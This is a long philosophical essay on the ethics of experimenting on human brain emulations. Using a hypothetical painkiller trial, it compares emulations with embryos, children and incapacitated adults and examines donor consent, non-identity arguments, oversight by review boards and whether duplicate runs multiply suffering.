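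Embryologists face a version of the emulation problem. They can now use stem cells to make embryo models, structures that imitate parts of early development without an egg or a sperm. In a briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics asks whether it is consistent to forbid an experiment on embryos but allow it on models that closely resemble them. So far ISSCR has responded by tightening its rules. Its 2025 update requires special review for all research on human embryo models and bans attempts to grow one to the point where it could survive, according to Progress Educational Trust's *ISSCR requires expanded oversight of embryo models bans ectogenesis*. ISSCR evidently doesn't think that being only a model makes something free for any use.

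### What an embryo could become, and what it is

Many opponents of embryo research accept that a week-old embryo feels nothing, but object because it could become a person. In a well-known 1980 reply, the philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote that Jimmy Carter was a potential president of the United States at the age of six, but this gave him no claim to command the army. In the same way, a being that could later acquire rights doesn't have them yet.

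Defenders of the argument from potential answer that Carter needed voters to become president, whereas an embryo develops by itself. But an embryo develops only in the right surroundings, and a frozen one needs a clinic, a womb and years of upbringing before it can reason about anything. A saved state made from a donor's scan needs only a computer and a command to run it. Anyone who protects frozen embryos for their potential should therefore protect the saved state at least as firmly. That would still allow the trial, because the file's potential survives every run, but it would stop the company from deleting its last copy afterwards.

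A saved emulation's history may matter more than its potential. During some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, sometimes for half an hour. The patient feels nothing, but nobody thinks the surgeons may let him die for convenience, because he was somebody before the operation and he expects to wake up. A saved emulation would resemble him if engineers had already run it, taught it to speak and then paused it, and deleting the only copy would end a life that had begun. If engineers have never run the emulation, there is no one waiting to wake up, and an embryo is the closer comparison.

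The American philosopher Don Marquis offered a different argument in *Why Abortion Is Immoral* (1989). He held that killing an adult is wrong mainly because it takes away her future, with all the experiences, projects and pleasures it would have contained. A fetus also has "a future like ours", so he concluded that killing it is wrong for the same reason, whether or not it is a person yet. Marquis denied that his theory makes contraception just as bad. Contraception also prevents a valuable future, but he argued that before conception there is nothing definite that loses it. The egg could have joined with any of millions of sperm, and there is no reason to single out one pairing as the victim.

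An unused saved state is closer to the egg than to the fetus. The file is a definite thing, but it could lead to one long life, a thousand short ones or none at all, so there is no single future that it would lose. A running emulation is a single subject and would have a single future if the company left it on, so Marquis' theory makes even painless deletion a serious loss. Unlike McMahan's account of time-relative interests, the theory does not discount the loss when psychological ties are weak, so an emulation with a newborn's mind loses as much as one with an adult's. But Marquis was explaining why killing is wrong, and his theory gives no reason to prolong an untreated run whose remaining minutes would contain only pain.

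Other philosophers base a being's moral status on the kind of being it is. This would explain why a baby has full human rights although it can reason no better than a cat. McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, quotes a 2010 article by S. Matthew Liao for the idea that such rights come from "belonging to the kind of beings that typically have the relevant attributes". Liao's own theory in that article is more specifically that a being has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the genes that direct the growth of a brain able to act for moral reasons. He distinguishes this from potential, because an embryo already has these genes. In a later essay on artificial intelligence, he suggested that a machine with the physical basis for moral agency would have rights too.

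On the simplest version of this view, whether an emulation is protected depends on how one describes the kind. If the kind is the biological human species, no emulation belongs to it. But philosophers introduced kinds to protect those who lack the usual abilities, and it would be perverse to use them to deny protection to a mind that has those abilities. An emulation that can reason and argue about right and wrong qualifies through its own abilities. A newborn-like emulation has to qualify through its kind, and it does if the kind is minds with a human organisation. Being generic even strengthens its case, since what matters on this view is what is typical of the kind.

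Liao's theory has a stranger result when applied to the saved state. The file specifies the complete wiring of a brain capable of moral agency, which is far more than a genome does. If that is enough, every backup has rights that a technician would violate by deleting it. Liao could reply that a frozen embryo contains the molecules that will build the brain, while the file contains only a description of one. That distinction seems reasonable, though it may be a small one, since the description needs only a computer to start working.

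McKeown would set the minimum higher, at sentience. He borrows a distinction between what matters *for* a thing and what matters *to* it. Switching off an old computer may matter for it, because it stops working, but doesn't matter to it. By this test, the company may delete an unused file but must take account of the emulation as soon as a run begins.

### The rules for people who cannot consent

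Infants and incapacitated adults can feel pain, so they are better comparisons for a run. In the United States, the Common Rule is the basic regulation for research on them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) defines a human subject as "a living individual" from whom researchers obtain information or samples through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information or samples they use.

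Identity matters only under the second condition. A study of old medical records may fall outside the rule if nobody can tell whose records they are. But if researchers burn a volunteer's arm, she is a human subject even if nobody ever learns her real name. The company intervenes directly, so it couldn't escape the rule by pointing out that the emulation matches no known person.

An emulation might escape the regulation because of the word "living", which the regulation doesn't define. CITI Program's *What Protections Apply to Deceased Individuals in Research?* explains that in practice the word excludes research involving only the dead. An emulation has no cells or metabolism, so a lawyer who argued today that it isn't living would probably win. The company could then go ahead without asking a review board. But unlike research on the dead, research on a conscious emulation can hurt its subject,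 so the company would have a better guide to what it may ethically do if it treated the emulation as living and applied the rules accordingly.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* (2017) sets limits on research with children. If a study carries no more than minimal risk, a review board can approve it with a parent's permission and, if the child is capable of giving it, the child's agreement. Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine check-ups. A riskier study must normally offer the child a prospect of direct benefit that justifies the risk.

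The limits are tightest when the child has nothing to gain. Under the eCFR's *Research involving greater than minimal risk and no prospect of direct benefit*, current in June 2026, the risk can be no more than "a minor increase over minimal risk". The study must also be likely to yield vitally important knowledge about the child's disorder or condition, and the experience must be comparable to what the child already faces. For example, a child with leukaemia who has had several bone-marrow samples taken might give one more. Both parents must normally agree.

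If a study fails these tests but addresses a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare, the US health secretary can still approve it after consulting experts and the public. Officials used this procedure in 2004 to let researchers give healthy children a single small dose of dextroamphetamine, a common treatment for attention deficit disorder.

The child's agreement is called assent, and "mere failure to object" does not count as assent. These rules apply to research that the US health department conducts or funds, but the Food and Drug Administration has nearly identical rules for drug trials by private companies.

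The US rules have no separate chapter for adults who have lost the capacity to consent. A legally authorized representative, often a spouse or an adult child, decides for them. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964, last revised in October 2024), an international statement of ethical principles, is more demanding. It allows doctors to include people who can't consent only if the research is likely to benefit them personally or involves minimal risk and burden. The representative must consider any wishes and values the person has expressed. If someone who can't give valid consent refuses to take part, doctors should respect the refusal.

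### The painkiller trial before a review board

If a review board treated each run as it would treat a child, it would first assess the risk. Thirty minutes of pain from a serious injury is far more than a child would face in a routine check-up, and it isn't an ordinary part of daily life, even though people do sometimes break a wrist. The board would also have to consider deletion. No regulation on research with children sets a limit on studies that end by killing the subject, because nobody would propose such a study.

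Next the board would look for a direct benefit. The company could claim one because the drug might relieve the pain in 500 of the runs, but the company causes that pain, and the emulation would be better off with neither the injury nor the drug. A trial on a child who already had a broken arm would be different, because the child would be in pain anyway and the drug might help.

A trial with no direct benefit is allowed to pose only slightly more than minimal risk, and this one poses much more. It would fail the other conditions too. The emulation has no disorder except the injury the company plans to simulate. The pain should not count as comparable to what the emulation already expects just because its schedule contains nothing else, since a guardian could then make any experiment acceptable by being cruel enough. The health secretary's special procedure is for problems that affect children.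 The nearest equivalent would be research on a problem that affects emulations, which this trial is not, because the painkiller is for humans.

The board would still need to ask who gives permission. The company is the obvious guardian because it has the emulation in its care, but it also profits from the trial. The engineers resemble parents in that they created the emulation, but they work for the company. If there was a donor, she has some connection to the emulation, but it is doubtful that her consent covers anyone but herself.

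The rules for wards of the state, who are children in the care of an agency or institution, offer the best model. Before a ward takes part in research that carries more than minimal risk and offers no direct benefit, the board must appoint an advocate with the experience to act in the child's best interests. The advocate must have no other connection with the research, the investigators or the guardian organisation. An emulation could have a similar advocate, perhaps paid by a public body.

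But a good advocate would refuse the trial. Representatives of incapacitated adults can sometimes accept a burden on their behalf because they know what the person would have wanted. A woman in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, for example, may say that she wants to help researchers after she can no longer consent. An averaged brain has never wanted anything, and an emulation that lost its donor's memories hasn't expressed any wishes of its own. The advocate would have to decide by the emulation's best interests, and half an hour of pain followed by deletion wouldn't serve them. Even if the advocate agreed, the trial couldn't go ahead, because parents and guardians cannot approve more risk than the rules allow.

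### Asking the emulation

Embryos, infants and adults who cannot consent each differ from an emulation in a different way. In this table, the embryo is less than 14 days old, and the running emulation is assumed to be conscious.

| | Sentient now | Has a past | Can be asked | Has a future apart from the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo | No | No | No | Only if someone implants it |
| Infant | Yes | A short one | No | Usually |
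| Incapacitated adult | Usually | Yes | Sometimes, and may have left instructions | Usually |
| Saved state | No | Only if a donor or an earlier run supplied one | No | Only if someone starts it for another purpose |
| Running emulation | Yes | What the file contained, plus the run so far | Yes if it has an adult's mind, no if it is newborn-like | Only if someone pays to keep it on |

The company could use proxy consent only if the emulation were unable to answer for itself. The file can't answer, and a newborn-like emulation couldn't either, but the emulation the company most wants has an adult's mind and could. Although nobody can ask it before it exists, the experimenters could start the run, explain the trial and ask before they begin the injury. Ten minutes of this in each run would add a third to the cost, or $3.3 million to $13.3 million at natural speed. That expense would not justify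 treating the emulation as unable to consent.

The emulation would also have to be free to refuse. If the experimenters delete it either way, or delete it sooner when it says no, its agreement means little. The company would have to let an emulation that refused keep running, or at least pause and store it with a real prospect of restarting it.

McKeown argues that what we owe an artificial being depends partly on how its body lets it act on its choices. A baby can cry, and a patient with dementia can turn away or pull out a drip. An emulation can do only what its simulated body allows, and the company designs that body. If the engineers haven't connected its voice, they can't tell from its silence whether it objects.

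Engineers could also choose an emulation that would never say no. In a *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, a forum user pointed out that people formed the concept of consent in a world of humans and other animals. The concept should suit an emulation of a human brain better than a mind invented from scratch. But if engineers made a hundred saved states and kept the most obliging one, they would have decided its answer before asking for its consent.

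If the emulation did agree freely, the company could borrow a design from research on human volunteers. In the cold pressor test, a volunteer holds one hand in icy water and takes it out when the pain becomes too much, and researchers record how long that takes. The emulation could likewise end the pain whenever it chose, and the company could still compare treated and untreated runs. If the drug works, the treated runs should last longer on average. The company would still have to justify deleting the emulation, because an emulation could agree to the pain without agreeing to be deleted.

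### "It would not exist without the trial"

The company has the most control over what the table's last column describes. A healthy infant goes home after a study, whereas the emulation has no life outside the trial because the company hasn't provided one. The company may still reply that the emulation owes its existence to the trial, and so is no worse off than it would otherwise have been.

This resembles the non-identity problem, which Parfit named and made famous in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child and, because she is so young, gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have given a better start to a different child, from a different egg and sperm. The child she actually has would never have existed, so if its life is worth living, her decision wasn't worse for it. She still seems to have had a reason to wait,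 and the problem is to explain that reason when her decision made nobody worse off.

Parfit's puzzle applies only to lives worth living, and an untreated run is not one. The company could change that by giving each emulation two pleasant hours first. Suppose it pays the additional $40 million to $160 million this would cost across 1,000 runs. Each emulation would then have a short life that is good on balance, and would not have existed without the trial.

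Even so, the company's position differs from the girl's. She can't give the same child a better start by waiting, but once the run is under way, the company can give the same emulation a better half-hour by not injuring it. The company can't defend the injury by saying that it would never have paid for a run without the pain, just as parents who beat their son can't defend themselves by saying that they would never have had him if they had been forbidden to beat him.

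The American philosopher Gregory Kavka described a similar bargain in 1982. A rich man offers a couple $50,000 to have a child and give it to him as a slave, and they accept because they want a yacht. The child may have a life worth living, and wouldn't have existed without the bargain. Kavka thought the couple clearly act wrongly. He explained this by extending Kant's principle that we must not treat rational beings merely as means, so that it also forbids treating the *creation* of a rational being merely as a means. The painkiller company would violate both parts of the principle if its emulation can reason.

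A real non-identity problem could arise earlier, when the company decides which emulation to build. Suppose it could grow a brain that will develop chronic pain or a different one that will not. The first emulation can't complain that it should have been the second. Parfit suggested that if the same number of people will exist either way, it is worse if those who exist have a lower quality of life than those who would have existed instead. The company would therefore have a reason to build the healthy emulation, even though building the other one would make nobody worse off. Only a strong medical case for studying chronic pain could outweigh this reason.

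People already debate whether it is acceptable to create embryos in order to experiment on them. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research (Darroch, 2026, *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research*). Before that, they could use only embryos left over from fertility treatment. Those embryos are too developed to show what happens in the first hours after fertilisation, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). The 14-day limit stays, nobody may implant the embryos, and a national committee must find each project "justified and proportionate" (Aleteia, 2026, *Les Pays-Bas autorisent la création d’embryons humains pour la recherche*).

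Lawmakers have generally found it more troubling to make embryos for research than to use those left over from couples' attempts to have a child. If owing one's existence to an experiment made the experiment acceptable, embryos made for research should be less troubling, because they would never have existed without it. According to Kheriaty's *On Embryo-Destructive Research*, President Clinton accepted most of an expert panel's case for funding embryo research in the 1990s but refused to fund embryos made exclusively for it. According to the German news report *Niederlande*, the senator Marc de Vries said in the Dutch debate that creating embryos only to experiment on them and destroy them was morally indefensible.

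The critics may be wrong to see so large a difference. Fertility clinics often create more embryos than they expect to implant, so they too make some that they will probably discard. And an embryo destroyed within 14 days never knows why anyone made it. Hilde Wendel, one of the Dutch law's sponsors, argued that other interests can outweigh an embryo's claim to protection. The law's supporters don't claim that embryos benefit from being created. Wendel's argument is easier to accept when the embryo can't feel anything, which is one reason for the 14-day limit.

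The company might still hope to take over runs that another laboratory has finished with and is about to delete, much as researchers use leftover embryos. It is reasonable to say that using a leftover embryo causes no further loss. But a conscious emulation due for deletion in half an hour still has that half-hour to live through. Similarly, a surgeon may not operate on a condemned prisoner without anaesthetic because the execution is tomorrow.

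## The scanned donor: whose consent counts

In the short story *Lena* (2021), by the British writer qntm, a neurology graduate named Miguel Acevedo lets researchers scan his brain in 2031. The story takes the form of an encyclopedia entry about the resulting file. Courts rule that Acevedo has no right to restrict its use, so people copy it freely and put the copies to work. At first the copies work willingly, because each one wakes up thinking it is starting an exciting research project. The original Acevedo comes to want all the copies deleted.

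The title refers to a real photograph. In 1973 engineers in Los Angeles scanned part of a Playboy picture of the Swedish model Lena Forsén to test image-processing software, and others went on using it for decades. Forsén had agreed to pose, but nobody had asked her about the scan or its later use. Unlike a photograph, however, a conscious emulation has feelings.

If the painkiller company builds its emulation from one volunteer, it needs permission to scan her brain, to use the data and to run the experiment. The donor can agree to the scan and, within limits, to the use of her data. It is much less clear that she can agree to the experiment, because somebody else will feel the pain.

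### What a donor can sign

Consent to the scan is ordinary medical consent with unusually high stakes. According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, an interview with Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 Roadmap, scanning will most likely destroy the original brain. It is therefore something like assisted suicide with unknown odds of success. For this reason, the donor may be dying or already dead when scanned, and may not exist afterwards to be consulted.

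*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes rules for choosing the first donor. Volunteers would be between 21 and 65 and would train for a long period, so that anyone with doubts could drop out in time. Researchers on the project and their families could not volunteer, because they would feel pressure to say yes. The Human Genome Project barred staff at its laboratories from donating DNA, partly for the same reason. Feygin and colleagues admit that nobody could give volunteers a complete list of the risks, because nobody knows what others will later do with the scan.

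The rulings against Acevedo in *Lena* are plausible. People already give permission for uses of their data that nobody has planned yet, which US research regulations call broad consent. Donors can also lose control of what they give. In 1990 the California Supreme Court ruled that John Moore, a leukaemia patient whose doctor had turned his spleen cells into a patented cell line, did not own the cells once they had left his body. He could sue only because the doctor hadn't told him about the plan for the cells.

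Brain data differ from cells and genomes because an emulation made from them may be a separate individual. Feygin and colleagues ask whether a donor could retract her upload once it functions as one. When someone withdraws from an ordinary study, the researchers can often delete her file and leave nobody worse off, but deleting a running emulation may end a life. The donor could still reasonably insist that the company start no further runs, but she can no longer decide alone what happens to a run that has already begun.

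Feygin and colleagues also suggest that the Declaration of Helsinki would arguably cover experiments on an emulation, because an emulation would be identifiable human data. This would provide some protection, but it would wrongly leave the decision to the donor. When doctors study a patient's records, the patient's permission is enough because the records can't suffer. If the emulation is treated only as the donor's data, her permission would be enough here too, and if engineers remove whatever identifies her, the company may not need even that. It would be better to apply the Declaration to the emulation as a patient.

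A donor who agrees to be scanned and to have her data used hasn't thereby agreed to a trial on the emulation. A person who consents gives up a claim of her own. The donor can give up her claim not to have her skull opened, her claim to privacy, and her claim to a share of the profits. But the claim not to be burned during a run belongs to whoever would feel the burn. The donor's consent could cover the trial only if she and the emulation are the same person in the sense that matters, or if she has authority over the emulation.

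### Can a donor bind her copy?

Suppose the donor's form describes the injury, the half-hour of pain and the deletion, and the company leaves her memories in the scan. The emulation would wake up remembering that it had signed, and why. On Parfit's view of survival, it would be connected to the woman who signed in much the same way as she herself would be the next morning. People often commit their later selves, for example by taking out a mortgage. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, note that we hold people responsible for what they did earlier in life. They suggest that closely related copies of a digital mind might share rights and responsibilities in a similar way.

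Some clear-headed people would volunteer. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines a soldier who is willing to die for her country and might do so a hundred million times if other copies remained to continue her projects. He notes that in a 2009 survey, slightly more philosophers thought a person would survive destruction and replacement by an exact copy than thought she would die. When the survey was repeated in 2020, more chose death (about 40%) than survival (about 35%), so a company can hardly treat the question as settled.

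Live Science reports a version of the problem in which the volunteer is already an emulation. It makes a backup and agrees to a very painful or even lethal experiment, on the understanding that the experimenters will delete the suffering copy and restore the backup. Current norms forbid such self-experiments because some things are considered never acceptable for science. Sandberg notes that opinions about how much suffering and risk is unacceptable have changed over time, and whether to allow these experiments remains an open question.

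This is the most favourable case for advance consent because only minutes separate the one who agrees from the one who suffers. A human donor is in a different position because, if she survives the scan, she goes home while her emulations undergo the experiments. After 1,000 runs, the donor and 1,000 emulations will have remembered signing the consent form. She should sign only if she would accept being any of those emulations.

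Her authority to consent for the emulation also ends with the scan. Shulman distinguishes a person's copy-descendants, who continue from her, from her copy-siblings, who share an ancestor with her. Before the scan, the donor can see the emulation as a possible future of her own. Afterwards the two are siblings, and nothing that happens to one is part of the other's future. If the company wants to test a second drug next year, new consent from the donor will count for no more than a twin sister's would.

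An even more serious difficulty for the company is that nobody can give irrevocable consent to research. Both the US regulations and the Declaration of Helsinki allow participants to withdraw at any time. If a woman agrees to hold her hand in icy water and later tries to pull it out, a researcher who holds it under is assaulting her, despite her earlier consent. If the emulation is the same person as the donor, it has the donor's right to stop, and if it is someone else, it never agreed. Either way, the company can't rely on the donor's signature once the emulation objects.

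The best reply is that medicine sometimes lets people overrule their later selves. Some people with bipolar disorder sign Ulysses contracts, which instruct doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the wishes people express while competent should govern their care after dementia sets in. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, answered that the patient with dementia has interests of her own, which her earlier self may not have foreseen.

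Dworkin's side of this argument wouldn't justify the trial. Both kinds of instruction apply to someone who has lost the ability to judge, and a Ulysses contract is meant to help the person who signs it. An emulation that understands the experiment and wants it to stop has only changed its mind, and it would be suffering for other people's benefit.

Sandberg asks whether a contract that someone signed before being copied would bind both the original and the copy. A debt perhaps should bind both, and a court could divide it between them. But English and American courts rarely force people to do even ordinary jobs they have contracted to do, so they would not enforce a contract to keep suffering.

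The donor's views still matter as evidence. If she agreed to the experiments, an emulation that shares her reasons is more likely to agree too, and her earlier agreement makes its consent more credible. Her refusal should carry more weight than her permission. A company that ignored a donor's ban on painful experiments would wrong her, and would probably also create someone who shared her objection.

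### Taking out the memories

The company wants a generic emulation, so it would remove the donor's personal memories before the first run. This would weaken some of her claims, because the copy could reveal much less to the experimenters about private matters such as her debts or her affairs. The US rules on anonymous medical records are based on the same reasoning.

But the donor would still have claims. In 2015 researchers at Yale showed that they could identify individuals in a group of 126 from patterns of brain activity alone, with over 90% accuracy. The complete wiring of a brain would be far more distinctive. Besides privacy, a donor may care about how the copy is used. A pacifist might object to the army testing interrogation drugs on a copy of her brain, even if the copy remembered almost nothing of her life.

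The copy's own claims would be as strong as before, because it could still feel pain and would still have a stake in what happened next. Its connection to the donor would change, however. She may have volunteered because her sister died in pain, but the copy would not remember the sister or the consent form. On Parfit's account, the donor's promise might have been partly the copy's own because of the psychological ties between them, but the engineers would have cut those ties.

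The company therefore can't rely fully on both the donor's consent and the emulation being generic. The more closely the emulation resembles the donor, the better her consent fits it, but the less generic it is. If the emulation is thoroughly generic, the donor has less right to object, but also less standing to agree on its behalf. Pooling many brains makes this problem worse. In Bradley and Saad's story, thousands of people eagerly volunteer for the scans that go into Emma, but Emma herself is not among those who consented.

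### Could the emulation consent for itself?

If the donor can't consent for the emulation, and proxy consent is unavailable for so painful an experiment, the company has to ask the emulation. An emulation made from a donor's scan would presumably keep her language, but a pooled brain would have to be taught one before the company could ask it.

Doctors judge whether a patient can consent by asking whether she understands the information, sees that it applies to her, can reason about it and can state a choice. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, someone with amnesia may still be able to decide even if she can remember the relevant facts only briefly. An emulation with no memory of its life could probably follow an explanation of a painkiller trial.

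The emulation would find it harder to see how the explanation applied to itself. It would have to understand that it is an emulation, that the saved file will outlast it, and that it has no home to go back to. It would also have to weigh half an hour of severe pain without remembering a broken arm or even a bad toothache. The experimenters could let it feel a few seconds of the pain first, as pain researchers often do with human volunteers.

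Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma could give informed consent, partly because her makers need to deceive her to test whether she is safe. That objection is weaker here. Researchers running a painkiller trial might not tell the emulation whether it had received the drug, but it could agree to that in advance, as human volunteers do.

Their other objections apply more directly. If engineers shape an emulation so that it will agree, it can't have agreed to being shaped, because that came first. They also note that doctors demand much stronger evidence of consent from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having a routine operation for her own benefit. The trial is much more like giving a kidney, except that a kidney donor usually goes home afterward.

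#### Asking until the answer is yes

The company might get around a refusal by deleting the run and asking again. Suppose the emulation has a 5% chance of agreeing each time, depending on random noise in the run and the exact wording of the question. The chance of at least one yes in n attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which comes to 64% after 20 attempts and about 95% after 60. At ten minutes each, 60 interviews would take ten subjective hours and cost $200,000 to $800,000 at the early prices, about 2% of the cost of the trial. The company could then save the emulation just after it agreed and start all 1,000 runs from there. Every one of them would remember saying yes.

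The company might reply that ordinary trials recruit in much the same way. If researchers approach a hundred people and enrol the five who accept, the 95 refusals don't invalidate the five acceptances. But people who decline an ordinary trial go on with their lives. Those who accept also differ from the rest in their health, their values or their need for money, and their answers reflect those differences. If one mind refuses 19 times out of 20, the occasional acceptance probably reflects the noise or the phrasing.

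Restarting also gives the interviewer an unfair advantage. By the sixtieth attempt, the interviewer has learned which arguments frighten the emulation and which flatter it, while the emulation is hearing them for the first time. A fairer procedure would fix the script in advance, record every refusal and let the refusing runs continue. The company would need agreement in nearly all the interviews before it could call consent the emulation's settled view, and each run would still need a way to stop.

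#### Editing the emulation

Shulman describes experiments that would be even harder to consent to. Engineers could alter an emulation's software to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most such alterations to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill, while a few might make it more productive. Searching for those few would be practical only if researchers could delete the failures and reuse the computers. Shulman is predicting what competition would reward, not recommending it.

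An emulation in the painkiller trial could still ask to stop, but a change to the software might leave an emulation unable to exercise its right to withdraw, even if it had understood and agreed beforehand. An independent monitor would need to watch for this and have the power to end the experiment and the means to care for the emulation afterwards. Sandberg thinks we would have a duty to care for emulations damaged by flawed early scans, and might not be allowed to switch them off. Koene (2025) also lists discarding imperfect emulations among the key ethical issues in building emulations.

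Engineers could also use the same tools to make emulations that will consent. Shulman imagines them putting thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of education and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. They could test the copies' loyalties in staged situations and inspect the software directly. He expects competition to favour emulations that willingly accept deletion. A company that needed its subjects to agree could buy emulations already shaped to do so.

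Choosing a compliant donor can produce a compliant emulation without any editing. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, no one should use it for work without that consent, but they don't think consent is always enough to protect it. They worry about engineered consent, and also about an unusually compliant individual who copies itself to meet demand until its copies form a huge exploited class. Feygin and colleagues recommend a first donor who is passive and dislikes conflict, because they worry about what a powerful upload might do to humanity, but such a donor would also produce an emulation that is easy to talk into things.

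A subject who sincerely wants to take part in an experiment may still have a complaint if others gave it that desire. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers have given it a deep desire to dive into the sun and send back data. It knows where this desire came from and is delighted with it. According to Bradley and Saad, Schwitzgebel and Garza think creating Sun Probe would be wrong if the mission were trivial enough, because it would then lack self-respect. Schwitzgebel and Garza want human-grade AI to have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers chose.

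The company might hope to pass this test because developing a painkiller is not a trivial purpose. But Sun Probe enjoys its dive, while an emulation in an untreated run would spend its half-hour in pain. Editing it to agree would not reduce that pain. If the engineers made it indifferent to pain, the drug would have little to relieve and the trial would be useless. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making minds that will probably lead wretched lives, and they don't think a mind's being glad to exist removes the objection.

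In their 2015 paper, Schwitzgebel and Garza compare a creator's obligations to those a parent has to a child or a god has to its creatures. The comparison with a god applies literally to anyone running a simulated world, who can adjust a mind's psychology or undo the past by returning to a save point. If the company installs a wish to suffer for others, it is responsible for that wish and can't cite it as permission.

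One safeguard would be not to interfere with the emulation's resistance. In *Humanlike*, Schwitzgebel (2026) argues that artificial beings with humanlike moral standing should have both the capacity and the inclination to rebel if mistreated. An emulation of an ordinary human brain already has the inclination, provided nobody edits it out, but the company controls whether it has the capacity.

### Chomanski on who should hold the power

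A being in someone else's power needs more protection than a consent form, and Chomanski gives the most detailed account of what might provide it. Chomanski starts from Vrousalis' definition, on which you are vulnerable if you need something that only one party can supply and that party is free to withhold it. Each part of this definition is treated as a matter of degree, so you become less vulnerable if more people can independently supply what you need, if you need it less, or if rules limit anyone's freedom to withhold it.

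An emulation can't accept or decline its dependence before it exists. Many adults accept a good deal of vulnerability. Airline passengers depend on the pilot for their lives, and most people depend on their friends for much of their happiness. Chomanski argues that these cases differ from the emulation's because passengers choose to board and friends rarely depend on each other to survive.

In Chomanski's story of the genie and the frozen embryo, whether the man, Balthasar, may accept such power over a child is also a separate question from whether the genie may offer it. The second question is about what rules a society should have. In the just world, both may go ahead, and nobody needs to supervise them. In the cruel world, both would act wrongly, and inspectors wouldn't help because they would be just as cruel.

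The real world lies somewhere in between. Chomanski assumes that most people are mainly self-interested, so a real Balthasar wouldn't go out of his way to hurt the child but might neglect it when their interests conflicted. He might also not know what was good for it. Scientists who create emulations and the officials who supervise them would be in the same position. Chomanski rejects a complete lack of rules, but he also rejects a complete ban, which would give up the benefits and might encourage a black market. He wants protecting emulations to be in the interest of everyone involved, including the officials.

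#### Doubts about committees

Chomanski doubts that public bodies would do a good job of licensing and monitoring the creators of emulations and punishing abuse. Critics of proposals to license parents warn that interest groups would capture the system, and licences to make emulations would be worth more money than licences to parent. Several studies have found that mandatory reporting and investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing. Some scholars harshly criticise the performance of the review boards that approve human research, and others say that nobody has a workable way to measure it.

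Chomanski has the same worry about Sandberg's proposal to give emulations legal ownership or protection of their hardware, with encryption to keep intruders out. Ordinary, fallible people would have to enforce those rights too. Citizens could in theory challenge bad decisions through democratic institutions, but most voters know little about policy and might not care much about emulations.

Others have more confidence in committees. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* proposes that an ethics committee consent on behalf of a copied mind before its creation, since nobody can decide whether to be born. Whoever consents must put the new mind's interests before the success of the experiment. A committee that followed this rule might approve a well-planned life for an emulation, but could not approve the painkiller trial. Chomanski worries that a real committee might not follow it. Sloat's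 *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that the first conscious machines would have "no representatives in any ethics committee".

Chomanski's evidence should make us cautious about review boards, but it doesn't show that they fail. Critics can't show that either if nobody can measure how well boards work. A board can at least refuse permission before anyone gets hurt.

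#### Competing protectors

Chomanski would rather rely on competition. If emulations can do useful work and earn money, they would pay for protection from abuse, and companies would compete to provide it. An emulation that was unhappy with one protector could hire another. Companies would have a reason to look for mistreated emulations, because these would be potential customers. They might find secret laboratories by monitoring electricity use. Alternatively, emulations could choose their citizenship, and countries would compete to treat them well in return for taxes.

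This would reduce vulnerability in the way the definition suggests, by giving emulations more than one place to seek help. An emulation working as an accountant might benefit. But nobody has tried such a system, so there is even less evidence for it than for review boards.

The proposal also offers nothing to the subject of the painkiller trial. It works for emulations that can earn wages and move to another computer, and the company has designed its trial around one that can do neither. Thirty minutes is hardly long enough to compare protection plans, and most of the 1,000 runs would probably never learn that any existed.

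Chomanski sees a similar gap for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts. The remedy proposed for them, which would fit the trial better, is to let outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. If a court awarded $50,000 for each of the 500 untreated runs, the company would owe $25 million, which is within the range of what the trial itself would cost. Chomanski admits that plaintiffs would then profit from abuse, and suggests that the creators' liability insurers might help to limit it. Countries might also compete to attract laboratories by defining abuse more narrowly, a problem Chomanski doesn't know how to solve.

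In a footnote, Chomanski adds that if emulation preserved personal identity, people could hire a protection agency before the scan to look after their emulated lives. A donor could do this even if the emulation would be a different person, much as parents arrange a guardian for a child. She could refuse to release her scan unless the company accepted an independent monitor, gave the emulation in every run a way to stop the pain, and set aside money to store and restart any emulation that said no. She would need to negotiate these terms before the scan, while the company still needed her signature.

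## One saved mind run a thousand times

Anyone asked to approve the painkiller trial would want to know how much suffering it involves. If each run counts separately, the 500 runs without the drug contain 250 subjective hours of unrelieved pain. But every run starts from the same file, and if those 500 runs were identical throughout, together they might produce only a single half-hour of pain.

### One pain or five hundred

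Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers two brains identical down to the last atom. On the view he calls Duplication, they have two experiences that feel exactly the same, while on the view he calls Unification, they share one. He is counting only experiences, and leaves aside whether there would be one person or two. If 500 identical runs each contain 30 minutes of pain, the total is 250 hours under Duplication and 30 minutes under Unification.

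Bostrom points out that this dispute affects what people should do. Suppose someone is deciding whether to copy a brain in severe pain. On Unification the copy adds no pain, so concern about suffering gives no reason not to make it. Bostrom finds this far-fetched, and Unification has even less plausible consequences if the universe is infinite, as it may well be. Random processes would then almost certainly produce every possible state of a human brain somewhere. Every pain a torturer could cause would already exist, and on Unification the torturer would add nothing to it.

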